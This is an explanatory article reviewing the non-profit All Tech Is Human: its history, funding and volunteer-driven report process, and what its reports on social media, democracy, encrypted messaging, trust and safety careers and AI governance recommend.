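# All Tech Is Human's reports and working groups on responsible AI and trust and safety

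## What is All Tech Is Human, and how does it make its reports?

All Tech Is Human is a New York non-profit that brings together people from companies, government, universities and civil society who work on the social effects of technology. David Ryan Polgar, a consultant and speaker on technology ethics, founded it in 2018. The organisation holds summits, runs a job board and a mentorship programme, and hosts a large discussion group on Slack. Since 2020 it has also published free reports on social media, democracy, human rights and artificial intelligence (AI). Volunteers have helped produce many of them, often in groups of a hundred or more, according to the organisation.

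All Tech Is Human calls its field Responsible Tech, meaning work to reduce technology's harms and align it with the public interest. Two specialties within that field come up throughout the reports. Responsible AI means building and using AI systems with attention to fairness, safety, transparency and accountability, for example by testing a hiring system for bias before a company adopts it. Trust and safety is the work, mostly inside online platforms, of protecting users from abuse, fraud and harmful content. It includes writing a platform's rules and deciding what to remove under them.

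In its ten principles, All Tech Is Human argues that a small group of people makes decisions about technology that affect billions, that new products arrive faster than anyone can weigh their effects, and that people who would like to change this often do not know of one another. It proposes a neutral meeting place, open to every discipline, and favours "collective action, not just individual thought leadership". A report with a hundred contributors puts that preference into practice, which partly explains why the organisation makes its reports this way.

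### History and funding

All Tech Is Human began by holding events. An early version of its website dates the first gathering, in Manhattan, to March 2018 and a larger "ethical tech summit" to that autumn, with the browser maker Mozilla and the anti-hate group ADL among the partners. It later held events in New York, Seattle and San Francisco. Its Slack group grew alongside the reports. An early sign-up form listed over 1,900 members, and the group had 5,000 in 61 countries by February 2023. The current website lists more than 10,000 in over 100 countries. These totals include inactive members.

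Foundations pay for much of the work. In late 2021 All Tech Is Human announced more than $650,000 in funding from the Ford Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Susan Crown Exchange, and named Pivotal Ventures, Melinda French Gates's investment company, as another backer. By early 2023 its funders also included Schmidt Futures and Unfinished, and the organization was building a second source of income from employers looking for staff. The Siegel Family Endowment, a New York foundation, joined later and then supported research fellows.

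All Tech Is Human has legally been a project of larger charities. Its first known host was the Hopewell Fund, a US public charity that houses new projects. Under this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, a project receives grants through the host's charitable status and the host takes legal responsibility for the money. All Tech Is Human's current team page lists a different host, the Social Science Research Council, a non-profit for social research. A hosted project's income and spending are normally included in the host's accounts, so the easiest way to learn about All Tech Is Human's finances is through its own announcements.

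The listed funders are foundations, but technology companies take part in other ways. Staff of Facebook, Google, Microsoft and TikTok have appeared in reports or at summits. Polgar was a member of TikTok's Content Advisory Council, an outside panel that advises the platform, around the time *Improving Social Media* carried an interview with a senior director of trust and safety at TikTok. The organisation considers such contact desirable under its principles, because it aims to bring together parties who distrust each other. The contact is still relevant when a report discusses what platforms should do.

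### The main reports, 2020 to 2026

All Tech Is Human describes its earlier reports on its reports page, and its *Responsible AI* page covers most of its later work on AI.

- September 2020: *Responsible Tech Guide*, a directory of people, organisations and careers in the field, which the organisation has updated regularly.
- By 2021: *The Business Case for AI Ethics*, interviews with 28 practitioners on how to turn AI ethics into everyday company practice.
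- February 2021: *Improving Social Media*, 42 interviews on the problems of social media platforms and possible remedies.
- 2022: *HX Report*, on designing digital spaces around "human experience".
- 2022: *Co-Creating a Better Tech Future*, community members' ideas of a good technological future and how to reach it.
- 2022: *AI & Human Rights*, a survey of seven areas, from automated decisions to autonomous weapons.
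- February 2023: *Tech and Democracy*, on digital governance, false information, radicalisation and elections.
- 2024: *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, a white paper with the child-protection group Thorn on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.
- 2024: *AI Governance Workshop Summary*, the record of a workshop that IBM Research sponsored.
- 2024: *2024 Ecosystem Pulse Report*, a study of the organisation's own audience.
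- 2025: *Responsible Tech Community Report*, 25 interviews on the value of community in the field.
- 2025: *AI Assurance Ecosystem Workshop Summary Report*, on the testing, auditing and certification of AI systems.
- 2025: *Responsible AI Impact Report*, a review of civil society's work on AI and its priorities for 2026.
- 2026: *Responsible Tech Guide 2026*, the newest edition of the directory.

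The dates of the 2022 titles are partly inferred. All Tech Is Human counted four reports for that year without naming them, and the three listed here plus that year's edition of the *Guide* would make four.

### From public call to free release

Calls for volunteers, newsletters and acknowledgement pages document most of the production process, which starts with a public invitation. For *Improving Social Media*, All Tech Is Human posted an online form asking for collaborators on an overview of the main problems and the people working on them. The organisation had already planned the interviews and set the release date, 17 February 2021. According to the form, the project aimed to inform policymakers, platforms and the media, and to build a community around Responsible Tech. The community-building aim matters when judging the report, because a good method for drawing people in may not be the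 best one for producing analysis.

People who answer a call join an open working group, a volunteer group of newcomers and experienced practitioners. By the organisation's count, *Improving Social Media* had 100 collaborators, the first three reports had over 200 between them, and the group for the *HX Report* had 150 members. The call for the 2023 *Guide*, in All Tech Is Human's newsletter *Responsible Tech Guide working group!*, was open to both new and established people in the field and set no entry requirement. Polgar helped to lead that group, which was due to hold its first check-in on 22 June 2023 and finish in time for a summit on 14 September, twelve weeks later. Because the members lived in many countries, the plan was for them to do most of the work through shared documents, Slack and email, at times that suited them.

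It is harder to tell from outside how the reports are researched and drafted. The chapters of *Tech and Democracy* are short surveys with links to news articles, journal papers, official documents and campaign groups' websites, and none names an author. All Tech Is Human has also described the authorship in two ways. In an announcement on the Social Science Research Council's *Tech & Democracy report* page, it described the report as "co-created with a team of over 100 volunteers". In the finished report's acknowledgements, it credits its "small-but-mighty team" with developing the material and gives the volunteers an assisting role. Both descriptions could be accurate, but neither shows how much of the text volunteers wrote.

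Most reports also include profile interviews and a list of organisations. A profile interview is a short written interview in which a practitioner responds in the first person to prompts such as "Tell us about your role". The answers are presented as the practitioner's own view. A typical list entry in *Tech and Democracy* gives an organisation's name, its description of itself in quotation marks, a web address and a resource such as a podcast or research project. An entry shows that the compilers knew of the organisation and thought it relevant, but it does not assess the organisation's work.

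A few people then edit the text, and All Tech Is Human releases the report for free, usually as a PDF and often next to an event. It scheduled *Tech and Democracy* for 28 February 2023, the day before a summit at the Canadian consulate in New York, and planned a London event for 250 people in April. The report includes an email address for suggested improvements and a web address for the latest version. Some later publications are free but require readers to fill in a form before downloading them, as the 2025 *Responsible Tech Community Report* does.

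The public documents do not cover how a working group settles disagreements about content, who checks the facts before release, or how the organisers choose interviewees. The closest thing to a set of rules is the community's code of conduct, which All Tech Is Human (2025) reproduced in a guide for local event organisers. The code covers behaviour such as harassment and insults, with penalties ranging from a private written notice to a permanent ban, but it has no procedure for disputes over what a report should claim. It also bars members from quoting Slack conversations elsewhere without permission, so any argument about a draft there stays out of public view.

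*Tech and Democracy* contains some small errors. A page headed "20 recent job postings" lists 21, and one podcast is listed with another's description. A systematic check would probably have caught these.

### *Tech and Democracy* as an example

*Tech and Democracy* runs to 129 pages, and its table of contents allows a simple count of what fills them.

| Part of the report | Pages | Number of pages | Share (rounded) |
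|---|---|---|---|
| Cover, contents, welcome letter, the organisation and its principles | 1–8 | 8 | 6% |
| Analysis: introduction, four topics, summary and next steps | 9–19 | 11 | 9% |
| Discussion questions, values and diagrams | 20–24 | 5 | 4% |
| Profile interviews | 25–103 | 79 | 61% |
| List of organisations | 104–120 | 17 | 13% |
| Thanks to volunteers | 121–122 | 2 | 2% |
| Job titles and podcasts | 123–127 | 5 | 4% |
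| Ways to get involved | 128–129 | 2 | 2% |

Interviews and listings take up 101 pages, or 78 per cent of the report. The analysis covers four large subjects and a set of next steps in 11 pages, six of which also include a long quotation from a practitioner. The report is much fuller as a directory of people and institutions than as an argument about technology and democracy.

The interviews cover 41 people from 18 countries, at a little under two pages each. One of them is Akintunde Agunbiade, a technology lawyer in Nigeria who was then serving on the committee drafting that country's national AI policy. This range is the clearest product of the organisation's large network, and a small research team would have struggled to assemble it as quickly. According to a notice near the front, the content and perspectives are those of the individuals quoted and may not match the opinions of All Tech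 Is Human. The interviews fill well over half of the report's pages, and a proposal that appears only in an interview is one person's proposal, which neither the organisation nor the working group has endorsed.

The number of contributors is less certain than the number of interviews. The acknowledgements refer to "a volunteer cohort of over 100 individuals" and then thank 45 people by name, including three singled out for editing: Andrew McAdams, Elisa Fox and Nidhi Sudhan. All Tech Is Human does not explain how it chose the names, so the two figures may count different things, such as everyone who joined the group and everyone who completed a task. The totals of 100 and 150 for earlier reports also come from the organisation and need the same caution. They are best read as the broadest count of the group, since they don't measure how much each person did.

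### Who takes part

All Tech Is Human keeps better public records of the people it features than of its volunteers. On its *Responsible Tech Community* page, it lists some of the more than 400 interviewees, panellists and livestream guests it has presented, and notes that this total excludes the hundreds of people in its working groups and mentorship programme.

For several years the organisation lacked systematic information about its members. Sara M. Watson, an independent technology analyst who joined as a research fellow, said in the Siegel Family Endowment interview *Sara M. Watson reflects on the importance of building a responsible tech ecosystem* that "we only have anecdotal understanding" of who makes up the community. Watson wanted to know how many members had moved from policy jobs into industry, and what roles people with humanities or social science training now held. Watson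 had already noticed that young people were missing from the events and from Slack. The youngest speaker at a recent event about youth and technology had been a recent college graduate.

Watson's year-long project became the *2024 Ecosystem Pulse Report*, which covers the makeup and motivations of the organisation's audience, including the areas of work that attract members and the cities with the most involvement. All Tech Is Human's summary of the study gives no figures and does not explain how Watson gathered the data. It describes the network as "a proxy" for the wider Responsible Tech field. That is a generous assumption, because people who join a network based in Manhattan, with most of its events in London and a few American cities, may well differ from those who do similar work elsewhere. The study also covers the audience as a whole, so it cannot establish who the report volunteers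 were, since they are a small, self-selected part of that audience.

Strong interest in the field and a shortage of entry-level jobs help to explain why people volunteer. In 2023 the organisation's mentorship programme drew 700 applications from 49 countries in two weeks, and ethical AI overtook trust and safety as the most popular interest. Of the responsible AI roles on its job board, All Tech Is Human found that 35 per cent asked for five to six years of experience, 32 per cent for seven to nine, and 23 per cent for ten or more, leaving about one in ten for everyone else. A working group offers newcomers contacts and a published credit, and the 2023 call for volunteers openly addressed people who wanted to grow "in knowledge and network". At least one volunteer, Elisa Fox, joined the staff. One of the editors of *Tech and Democracy*, she appeared in the June 2023 newsletter as a recent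 addition to the team.

### From open groups to workshops and named authors

In May 2024 the organisation's website still listed six open working groups. Its 2026 page on responsible AI offers a "Working Groups waitlist" instead, and most of the newer publications on that page did not come from working groups.

Several of the reports come from workshops. In September 2024 All Tech Is Human held one in New York on AI assessments, audits and public oversight, and published a summary. IBM Research sponsored the workshop, and IBM had a stake in the subject because it sells AI systems of the kind that audits and public oversight would cover. All Tech Is Human ran another workshop in London, on AI assurance, with techUK, a British trade association, and the advisory firm Trilligent. A workshop summary records what presenters and participants put forward, so its origin is clearer than that of an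 unsigned chapter, but its content depends heavily on who was invited. The white paper with Thorn came from an expert working group, in which invited specialists or company representatives negotiate a text.

Other recent publications have named authors. Watson wrote the *Pulse Report*, and Rose Guingrich, a fellow from Princeton University, led a guide to AI companions and chatbots. According to a Rutgers AI Ethics Lab notice (2025), Rebekah Tweed was the lead author of the *Responsible AI Impact Report*, with strategic and editorial support from Polgar and two colleagues, and named outside contributors. In November 2024, All Tech Is Human appointed another research fellow, Deb Donig of the University of California, Berkeley (All Tech Is Human, 2024). The earlier reports relied on interviews and desk research, while the research presented in All Tech Is Human's *Introducing the Responsible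 Technology Workforce Series* draws on interviews and more than 5,700 job postings.

The newer model has clear advantages for readers, because a named author can answer for an error and another researcher could in principle repeat a count of job postings. It is worse for the newcomers whom the open groups set out to attract. Staffing may have contributed to the change. The June 2023 newsletter introduced a team of seven, while the current team page lists a president, an executive director and an associate director, along with fellows and advisers. All Tech Is Human still used the older format for its 2025 *Responsible Tech Community Report*, which combines profile interviews with a list of more than 100 organisations, much as *Tech and Democracy* did two years earlier.

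## What do the reports on social media, democracy and online safety recommend?

All Tech Is Human's reports on online platforms start from the view that no company, government or user can repair social media alone. *Improving Social Media* (2021) applies this idea to platforms in general, *Tech and Democracy* (2023) to public debate and elections, and a 2024 white paper to the dispute over encrypted messaging. A short guide from 2025 covers careers in trust and safety.

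### *Improving Social Media*

The first report is about how to move from reacting to each new scandal to preventing harm. All Tech Is Human bases its answer on eight "interlocking roles": platforms, users, policymakers, tech workers, news media, advertisers, funders and the "Knowledge Base", roughly the researchers and others whose work informs everyone else. The roles interlock because each group controls something that affects the rest. For example, advertisers supply most of a platform's income, and legislators decide what it is liable for.

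Polgar (2021), in *Improving Social Media Starts Here*, explains the idea by comparing it to road safety. Carmakers added seat belts and airbags, governments passed and enforced driving laws, drivers had to learn the rules and hold a licence, and advocacy groups put pressure on both industry and government. Polgar thinks the debate about social media is still in an "awareness stage", in which people point out problems and assign blame. He also blames platforms for exploiting people's data and attention, news outlets for telling a simple story of tech companies against reformers, and legislators for doing very little. The main US law on the subject, Section 230, dates from 1996 and largely shields websites from liability for what their users post.

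The report has a three-page overview of the issues and two pages on a "grid approach". Judging by Polgar's article, which uses misinformation as its example, the approach means taking one issue and working through what each group could do about it. Platforms have to decide when to take a post down. Their staff can change how people comment and share, or add friction, such as a prompt to open an article before sharing it. Advertisers can withhold money from a platform that handles the problem badly. Legislators and courts have to settle the status of platforms, which are private businesses with their own free-speech rights but which many people treat almost as public authorities.

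Polgar raises all of these points as questions and does not answer them. The example also includes no task for news outlets, funders or researchers, although the framework counts them as part of the solution. The road safety comparison is more specific than the proposal it is meant to support, because each group involved in road safety has a known job.

Polgar writes that all the groups have the same goal, a social media landscape that limits harm and serves democracy, but later reports that they often hold "fundamentally incompatible views" of what an ideal one would look like. The trade-offs in the article support the second claim. More moderation may reduce hate speech, but it gives companies more power over what people can say. More secure messaging pleases privacy advocates but frustrates those who track extremists. Decentralised networks, which no single company runs, leave each user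 with more of the work. Polgar responds that the process will be political, with the same compromises as healthcare or public safety. That is reasonable, but it means a meeting of all eight groups is only a first step, and the framework has no method for deciding which groups should compromise.

The interviews, which fill 92 pages, contain more definite views. In the extracts that All Tech Is Human published, Julie Inman-Grant, Australia's online safety regulator, says she prefers the carrot but that "there are times the stick is definitely needed". She wants platforms to be more transparent and to answer for harms that occur on them. Amanda Lenhart of the research institute Data & Society worries that the scale of moderation pushes platforms towards automated systems, which lack nuance and often punish users who do not resemble the platform's "imagined average user". The two positions are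 compatible in principle but conflict in practice, because a platform that fears penalties for leaving harmful posts up has a reason to automate more.

The interviewees also differ on who should fix the problem. Dona Bellow, then a responsible innovation manager at Facebook, hopes more people who understand psychology and how to support vulnerable groups will get involved. Yael Eisenstat, who formerly led Facebook's work on election integrity, says the problem "cannot just be left to technologists to solve and lawyers to debate". Ethan Zuckerman, another interviewee, later published *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (2026) on his website. Middleware is outside software that sits between a platform and its users and lets them choose how to filter what they see. It would shift some control from companies and regulators to users, which raises Polgar's worry again about how much work users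 can take on.

Speakers disagreed more clearly about the law in a livestream that accompanied the project in January 2021. According to All Tech Is Human's *2021 Responsible Tech Year-in-Review* (2021), Sarah T. Roberts, who studies content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that moderation mainly protects a platform's brand, and that Section 230 lets firms choose how much to moderate because they aren't liable either way. The public cannot tell whether platforms apply their own rules consistently, and Murtaza Shaikh of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, wanted that fixed before any discussion of new oversight or legislation. On liability, Shaikh thought the useful question was whether lawmakers could write rules specifically for social media companies, outside the ordinary criminal law.

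### *Tech and Democracy*

By 2023 the question had widened to how digital technology affects public debate, elections and government, and All Tech Is Human divided it into four topics.

The first chapter covers digital governance, which includes both the rules governments make for technology and the rules companies make for themselves. It argues that governments need to regulate technology companies and social media platforms. Legislators usually act late, and decentralised technologies make it harder to determine who is liable. The chapter does not say which rules should come first. It calls civil society gatherings "critical" to building new governance structures, citing All Tech Is Human's own summits as an example.

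The chapter on information integrity is the most developed. It distinguishes misinformation, which people share believing it is true, from disinformation, which they spread with harmful intent. According to the chapter, fact-checking works but is a weak way to change minds. All Tech Is Human sees more promise in "pre-bunking", or warning people about a misleading claim or technique before they meet it, and in working with people whom a community already trusts. It also notes that most media literacy teaching is for the young, although studies have found that older adults share misinformation at a high rate. The underlying argument is that false stories appeal to people's fears and sense of identity, so correcting the facts removes only part of the attraction. This argument favours local work with particular groups over general awareness campaigns.

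All Tech Is Human covers content moderation and radicalisation together on a single page. Platforms earn money from attention, and outrage attracts attention, so their business model makes polarisation worse. Economic and social problems also contribute, so the organisation considers technical fixes necessary but insufficient. It mentions the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a body that technology companies set up to share work against terrorist content, and observes that humans still seem to moderate better than machines. For "potential solutions" it refers readers back to *Improving Social Media*, where Polgar's account of the method is mostly open questions.

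The report uses a classification of election interference from the democracy group Freedom House. Interference can be informational (manipulating online discussion), technical (restricting access to information, as in an internet shutdown) or legal (prosecuting opponents to silence them). The chapter presents tools such as Pol.is, on which large numbers of people can state and compare opinions, as promising, but recommends that developers keep the algorithms behind them free of harmful bias. Its passage on voting is unreliable. It says the Netherlands and Finland "have adopted electronic voting", but the Netherlands returned to paper ballots in the late 2000s and Finland gave up after a small trial in 2008. It also says Estonia has "experimented" with voting online, although Estonia has offered binding online voting since 2005.

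The closing pages compare ways to hold companies accountable. Under the EU's 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation, companies volunteered to cut off advertising income from disinformation, label political adverts and report on their progress. All Tech Is Human objects that companies face no tangible consequences for breaking these promises, so the code "relies solely on good faith". It has similar doubts about the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 White House document that set out five protections, including safe systems, data privacy and the right to opt out. It contrasts these with the EU's Digital Services Act, which is binding and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU has since brought the disinformation code into the Act's framework, with effect from July 2025. The Blueprint stopped being part of US policy when the Trump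 administration took office in January 2025.

Those outcomes support the report's scepticism about voluntary promises, but binding law has also had drawbacks. *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, credits the Digital Services Act with clear benefits but argues that it also helped turn trust and safety into "a dull compliance regime". Companies concentrated on satisfying European rules and could relax in the United States, where the law requires much less.

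The report's most distinctive proposal is that bodies with less direct economic stake in the industry, such as non-profits, should lead joint work between companies and governments. All Tech Is Human also wants working-class people and the Global South to have a larger part in this work. The reasoning is sound, since a company that leads talks about its own regulation has a conflict of interest. But non-profits need money too, and some of them get it from technology companies. All Tech Is Human also belongs to the group it would put in charge. The proposal would be stronger if it explained how the leading body should be funded and what it could do if a company refused to cooperate.

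### Privacy and child safety in encrypted messaging

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Neither the company that carries the message nor a hacker who breaks into its servers can read it, so the company can't search messages for child sexual abuse material. All Tech Is Human's *Balancing Privacy and Child Safety in Encrypted Environments* addresses this conflict. Many child-safety advocates think encryption without some way to detect such material makes it impossible to protect children proactively. Privacy advocates reply that encryption itself protects children as well as adults.

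Much of the dispute is about client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks an image before the phone encrypts and sends it. The simplest version compares a digital fingerprint of the image with those of known abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation argues in *Europe in ‘last chance saloon’* that messaging services can block known material this way without breaking encryption or intruding on privacy. The foundation, which runs Europe's largest hotline for removing such images, wants EU governments to pass a stalled law on the subject.

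Critics accept that the encryption stays intact but say the user loses the privacy it was supposed to provide. *Privacy and Protection*, a report by the children's rights groups CRIN and defenddigitalme, includes the objection that a government could use the same software for surveillance or censorship. BSR, which advises companies on human rights, similarly warns in *What does it mean for human rights?* that a government could require companies to block legitimate content it dislikes. The software compares an image with whatever is on the list, so the protection depends on who controls the list.

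For the white paper, All Tech Is Human interviewed 11 specialists from different disciplines. Those it consulted included Alec Muffett, a British security engineer who had worked on encrypted messaging at Facebook and who later published his full answers. In *Response to the @AllTechIsHuman report into End-to-End Encryption*, Muffett objects that scanning finds images only after someone has abused a child. He would focus on prevention. A phone could detect that a young user is about to send a nude photo and ask whether they trust the recipient, or warn them that the other person's account is new and has changed its name several times. The warning would stay on the phone and no report would go to the police, so a false alarm would do little harm and the software could be made sensitive. To find abusers, Muffett would rely on reports from users and on platforms sharing data about suspicious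 accounts.

Muffett called the original questions "massively biased" towards detecting images and thought they reflected the interests of the project's funder. Anne Collier, who ran the interviews, invited him to rewrite them. He still disagreed strongly with parts of the published paper but found it more balanced than most work on the subject.

All Tech Is Human concludes that the stalemate "is resolvable" and makes six recommendations:

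- promote reporting tools for users, and prevention
- use human rights law as the framework for a solution
- "shift perspective and initial steps"
- draw on lived experience and include diverse voices
- address "upstream choices and human vulnerabilities"
- create a new framework for dialogue

The sides come closest to agreeing on the first item. Muffett supports both parts of it, and BSR also recommends easier reporting and enough staff to review reports and hear appeals. A service can improve its reporting without reading anyone's messages, because the recipient of an abusive message already has it and can pass it on to the service. Better reporting helps less when everyone exchanging the images does so willingly, which is the case where child-safety groups most want scanning.

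The six recommendations neither endorse nor reject scanning by companies, though the summary sceptically calls it an "ostensible attempt" to protect people. The paper's optimism depends on policy analyst Heather West's idea that the two sides "often talk past each other". Better conversation would help if misunderstanding were the main obstacle. When asked whether having all parties work together would help, Muffett answered "Probably not, but I'm sure they'll try", and predicted a shouting match until their goals came into line. His view is more convincing on scanning, because both sides understand what the software does but disagree about whether anyone should install it.

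### The trust and safety career guide

The 2025 guide *Building a Career in Trust & Safety* is one of five "mini reports" on different fields. According to All Tech Is Human, each covers notable roles, reading, organisations, people to follow and strategies for finding a job. The trust and safety guide offers advice to individuals and does not set out what platforms should do.

Of the trust and safety roles on All Tech Is Human's job board, 32 per cent ask for three to four years of experience, 37 per cent for five to six, and 32 per cent for seven to nine, according to its *Trust & Safety* page. These shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because of rounding, so almost none of the roles are open to beginners. Built In's *How Do You Launch a Career in Trust and Safety?*, which draws on dozens of interviews for All Tech Is Human projects, offers some encouragement to people from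 other fields. Those who do well often combine experience in policy, engineering and product management, and many describe a "non-linear" career.

A career guide can do little about how much power trust and safety staff have once a company hires them. In *New 5Rights report exposes how tech companies silence trust & safety teams*, the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, wants safety staff to have the authority to challenge unsafe decisions and executives to record their reasons whenever they overrule those staff.

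### Who would have to do what?

The proposals vary a good deal in how specific they are about who should do what. Those that assign a task to a named person or group are easier to act on and to check later.

| Report | Proposal | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Social Media* | Slow the spread of misinformation | Platforms | Add friction to posting and sharing (raised as a question) |
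| *Improving Social Media* | Use financial pressure | Advertisers | Withhold spending (raised as a question) |
| *Improving Social Media* | Take a collective approach | All eight groups | Collaborate |
| *Tech and Democracy* | Go beyond fact-checking | Governments and civil society | Use pre-bunking and trusted local voices |
| *Tech and Democracy* | Regulate technology companies | Governments | No particular law |
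| *Tech and Democracy* | Change who leads joint work | Non-profits and similar bodies | Take the lead, by unspecified means |
| Encryption paper | Promote user reporting | Platforms, by implication | Improve reporting tools |
| Encryption paper | Use human rights law | Nobody in particular | Reason from a shared framework |
| Encryption paper | Create a framework for dialogue | All sides | Talk |

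The proposals on friction, advertising, pre-bunking and user reporting are the most usable. A platform could measure the effect of any change to its sharing button, for example. The calls for collaboration are much harder to assess, because almost any meeting would count as collaboration.

All Tech Is Human's reply to this criticism is that such problems have no single culprit and no single fix. *Tech and Democracy* compares them to a Rubik's Cube, on which turning one side disturbs the others. Polgar makes the same case with crime, which depends on policing, education and the distribution of wealth. This is a good argument against blaming one company for everything or expecting one law to solve it, but a weaker defence of vague recommendations, since a problem with eight contributors can have eight specific tasks, as road safety did.

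The vagueness may come more from All Tech Is Human's neutrality than from the complexity of the issues. The organization wants platforms, regulators and campaigners to keep attending the same events, and a firm position on scanning or liability could drive some of them away. The 5Rights Foundation campaigns for children and does not need to be a neutral host, so it risks less by telling companies to document their decisions.

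## What do the reports on artificial intelligence recommend?

All Tech Is Human wrote most of its AI reports for people who manage AI systems inside organisations. The first reports argue for AI ethics in general and survey the issues. Since 2024 the main subject has been AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and procedures that organisations and governments use to control how people build and use AI. The later reports are closer to daily practice, but few contain new evidence, and most record the opinions of invited practitioners.

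### The early reports

*The Business Case for AI Ethics*, planned for March 2021, was for employees who wanted their company to take AI ethics seriously and had to persuade its managers. In its call for volunteers, All Tech Is Human promised to "arm tech workers with the information, stats, and arguments" they needed by translating academic work into business language. The report's interviews offer practitioners' experience and opinions. Its approach works best when the ethical choice is also profitable, for example when a biased product would lose customers, and is weaker when the safer choice costs more.

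*AI & Human Rights* (2022) starts from the people an AI system affects, whose rights do not depend on whether respecting them pays. Barnard College, which names Rebecca Wright as a contributor, lists the seven areas:

- automated decisions and civil rights
- data privacy
- synthetic media and information integrity
- content moderation
- healthcare
- surveillance, predictive technology and criminal justice
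- cybersecurity and autonomous weapons

A newcomer can learn from such a broad survey where the problems are, but a hospital and an army need very different rules. The later reports concentrate on how an organisation could check its own systems.

### The New York workshop

The workshop that IBM Research sponsored in September 2024 covered assessments of the harm a system might do, audits that compare a system with a standard, and public oversight that lets outsiders test or question it. All Tech Is Human "set out to convene 75" practitioners, according to its description of the summary report, but its event page gives the attendance as 75.

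The organisers divided the life of an AI product into three stages. Before development, a company decides what the system is for and which data to use. Between development and deployment, it tests the system and decides whether to release it. After deployment, it monitors the system and deals with failures. All Tech Is Human's *AI Assessments, Audits, and Public Oversight Methods* explains that participants split by expertise into five discussion groups: planning and data; model development; testing; red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and public oversight; and audit and assessment. The newsletter *AI Governance report, upcoming livestream, and more!* (2025) lists the questions they discussed, including what they had learned from governing AI in their own institutions and what was missing.

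*The Missing Foundation in AI Governance*, an article by the organisation's executive director, Tweed, and its founder, Polgar, includes three of the findings. The first matters most just before release. Engineers often want to know whether a model has been "debiased", but they cannot tell when their work is good enough because fairness depends on context and has no standard measure. The second is that a single test for all countries is hard to design, because countries differ in their laws and in what they consider fair. The third matters mainly after deployment. Participants thought existing frameworks often leave open the question "who is responsible when an AI system is misused or causes harm?"

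None of the three passages covers planning or data, the work of the first stage. All three describe problems, based on participants' experience. That experience helps identify common difficulties but cannot establish how common they are.

All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Mixer recap* (2025) lists topics for further work that the organisation drew from the discussions. The first is access to data for outside auditors, who need to see enough to judge a system without exposing private information. Another is how to evaluate fine-tuned models, because tests of an existing model may no longer apply after a company adapts it with further training. The list also includes better red-teaming, more robust watermarks for AI-generated content, and the harm and job losses that groups of interacting AI agents might cause. Two of the 30 practitioners at the follow-up event were looking forward to agreed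 definitions. One of them, Lauri Goldkind of Fordham University, wanted a definition of AI governance.

IBM researcher Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval gave the opening talk on how to build a system of AI evaluation, so the company helped to frame the discussion as well as pay for it. All Tech Is Human does not say in its announcements whether IBM reviewed the summary. The published findings do not obviously favour IBM, since clearer liability would affect it as much as other AI suppliers.

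### The AI governance maturity model

A maturity model is a scale that shows an organisation how far it has come and what to improve next. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, designed one for AI because companies talk about ethics much more than they practise it. They cite a study of large companies in 2022 which found that 76 per cent made ethics commitments, employed AI ethics staff or engaged in thought leadership. Only 9 per cent reported documenting their data and models, and 2 per cent reported keeping a log of incidents.

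The model converts the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into about 60 statements under nine topics. A typical statement is "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to this AI system." Evaluators can score every statement or only the nine topics, and they skip those that do not yet apply, such as monitoring after release for a product still in design. They rate each item as low, medium or high on three measures:

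- **Coverage** is the share of the recommended activities that the company carries out.
- **Robustness** is how regular, systematic, well staffed, well funded, adaptable and company-wide the work is.
- **Input diversity** is the range of people inside and outside the company whose views inform the work.

Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1 out of 5, a total of 4 or 5 gives 2, 6 or 7 gives 3, 8 gives 4, and 9 gives 5. The evaluator must write down the evidence for each score so someone else can check it.

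Dotan and colleagues tried this on the topic "Measuring risk", using public documents from two companies. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* is an overview of about 1,200 words. Duolingo's standards for its English Test, which universities can use in admissions, are 18 pages long.

| Measure | OpenAI | Duolingo |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Low (1) | High (3) |
| Robustness | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
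| Input diversity | Low (1) | Low (1) |
| Total points | 3 | 6 |
| Score out of 5 | 1 | 3 |

OpenAI's overview covered performance and privacy but left out fairness and copyright. It reported that GPT-4 was 40 per cent more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content, without explaining how the company measured this. Duolingo's standards covered most of the recommended areas and set out goals and procedures, but they did not require the company to consult test takers or universities.

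The example is more useful for showing how the scoring works than for judging which company was safer. It compares a short overview for the public with a detailed standard for one product, both from 2023. OpenAI also published a much fuller 27-page plan that December, but it dealt only with catastrophic risks. An outside reviewer would also give a low score to a company that does good work but writes little about it.

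Evaluators can average the scores for each part of the NIST framework. High marks for governance and low marks elsewhere suggest that a company has written policies without carrying them out. But the model assesses procedures, not outcomes such as whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly. Dotan and colleagues chose this approach because the meaning of fairness varies with context. They accept that a company could learn to score well while causing harm.

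They also expected evaluators to disagree widely, and used the hackathon to study this. According to All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Governance Maturity Model* (2024), participants scored either their own employer, using internal information, or another company, using public documents. The event had 250 registrations and 180 active participants, who submitted 54 evaluations. The team, which included Dotan's firm TechBetter, used the participants' work and comments to revise the model. Of all the governance projects, this one came closest to an experiment. It could test whether people understood the scoring, but 54 evaluations of assorted companies are weak evidence of how well companies in general govern AI.

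The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, a university centre that IBM supports, funded the hackathon. The lab also gave Dotan an award, and the paper acknowledges the lab's grant. IBM's support is slightly awkward because the paper argues that technology companies have a conflict of interest when they write maturity models themselves. The statements are based on a public framework, which limits how far any funder could have shaped them.

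### The London workshop and ten common concerns

The invitation-only workshop in London in July 2025 was about AI assurance, which is the testing, auditing and certification of AI systems. All Tech Is Human's announcement, *AI Assurance Ecosystem Workshop in London on July 17*, lists speakers from industry, the UK government and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

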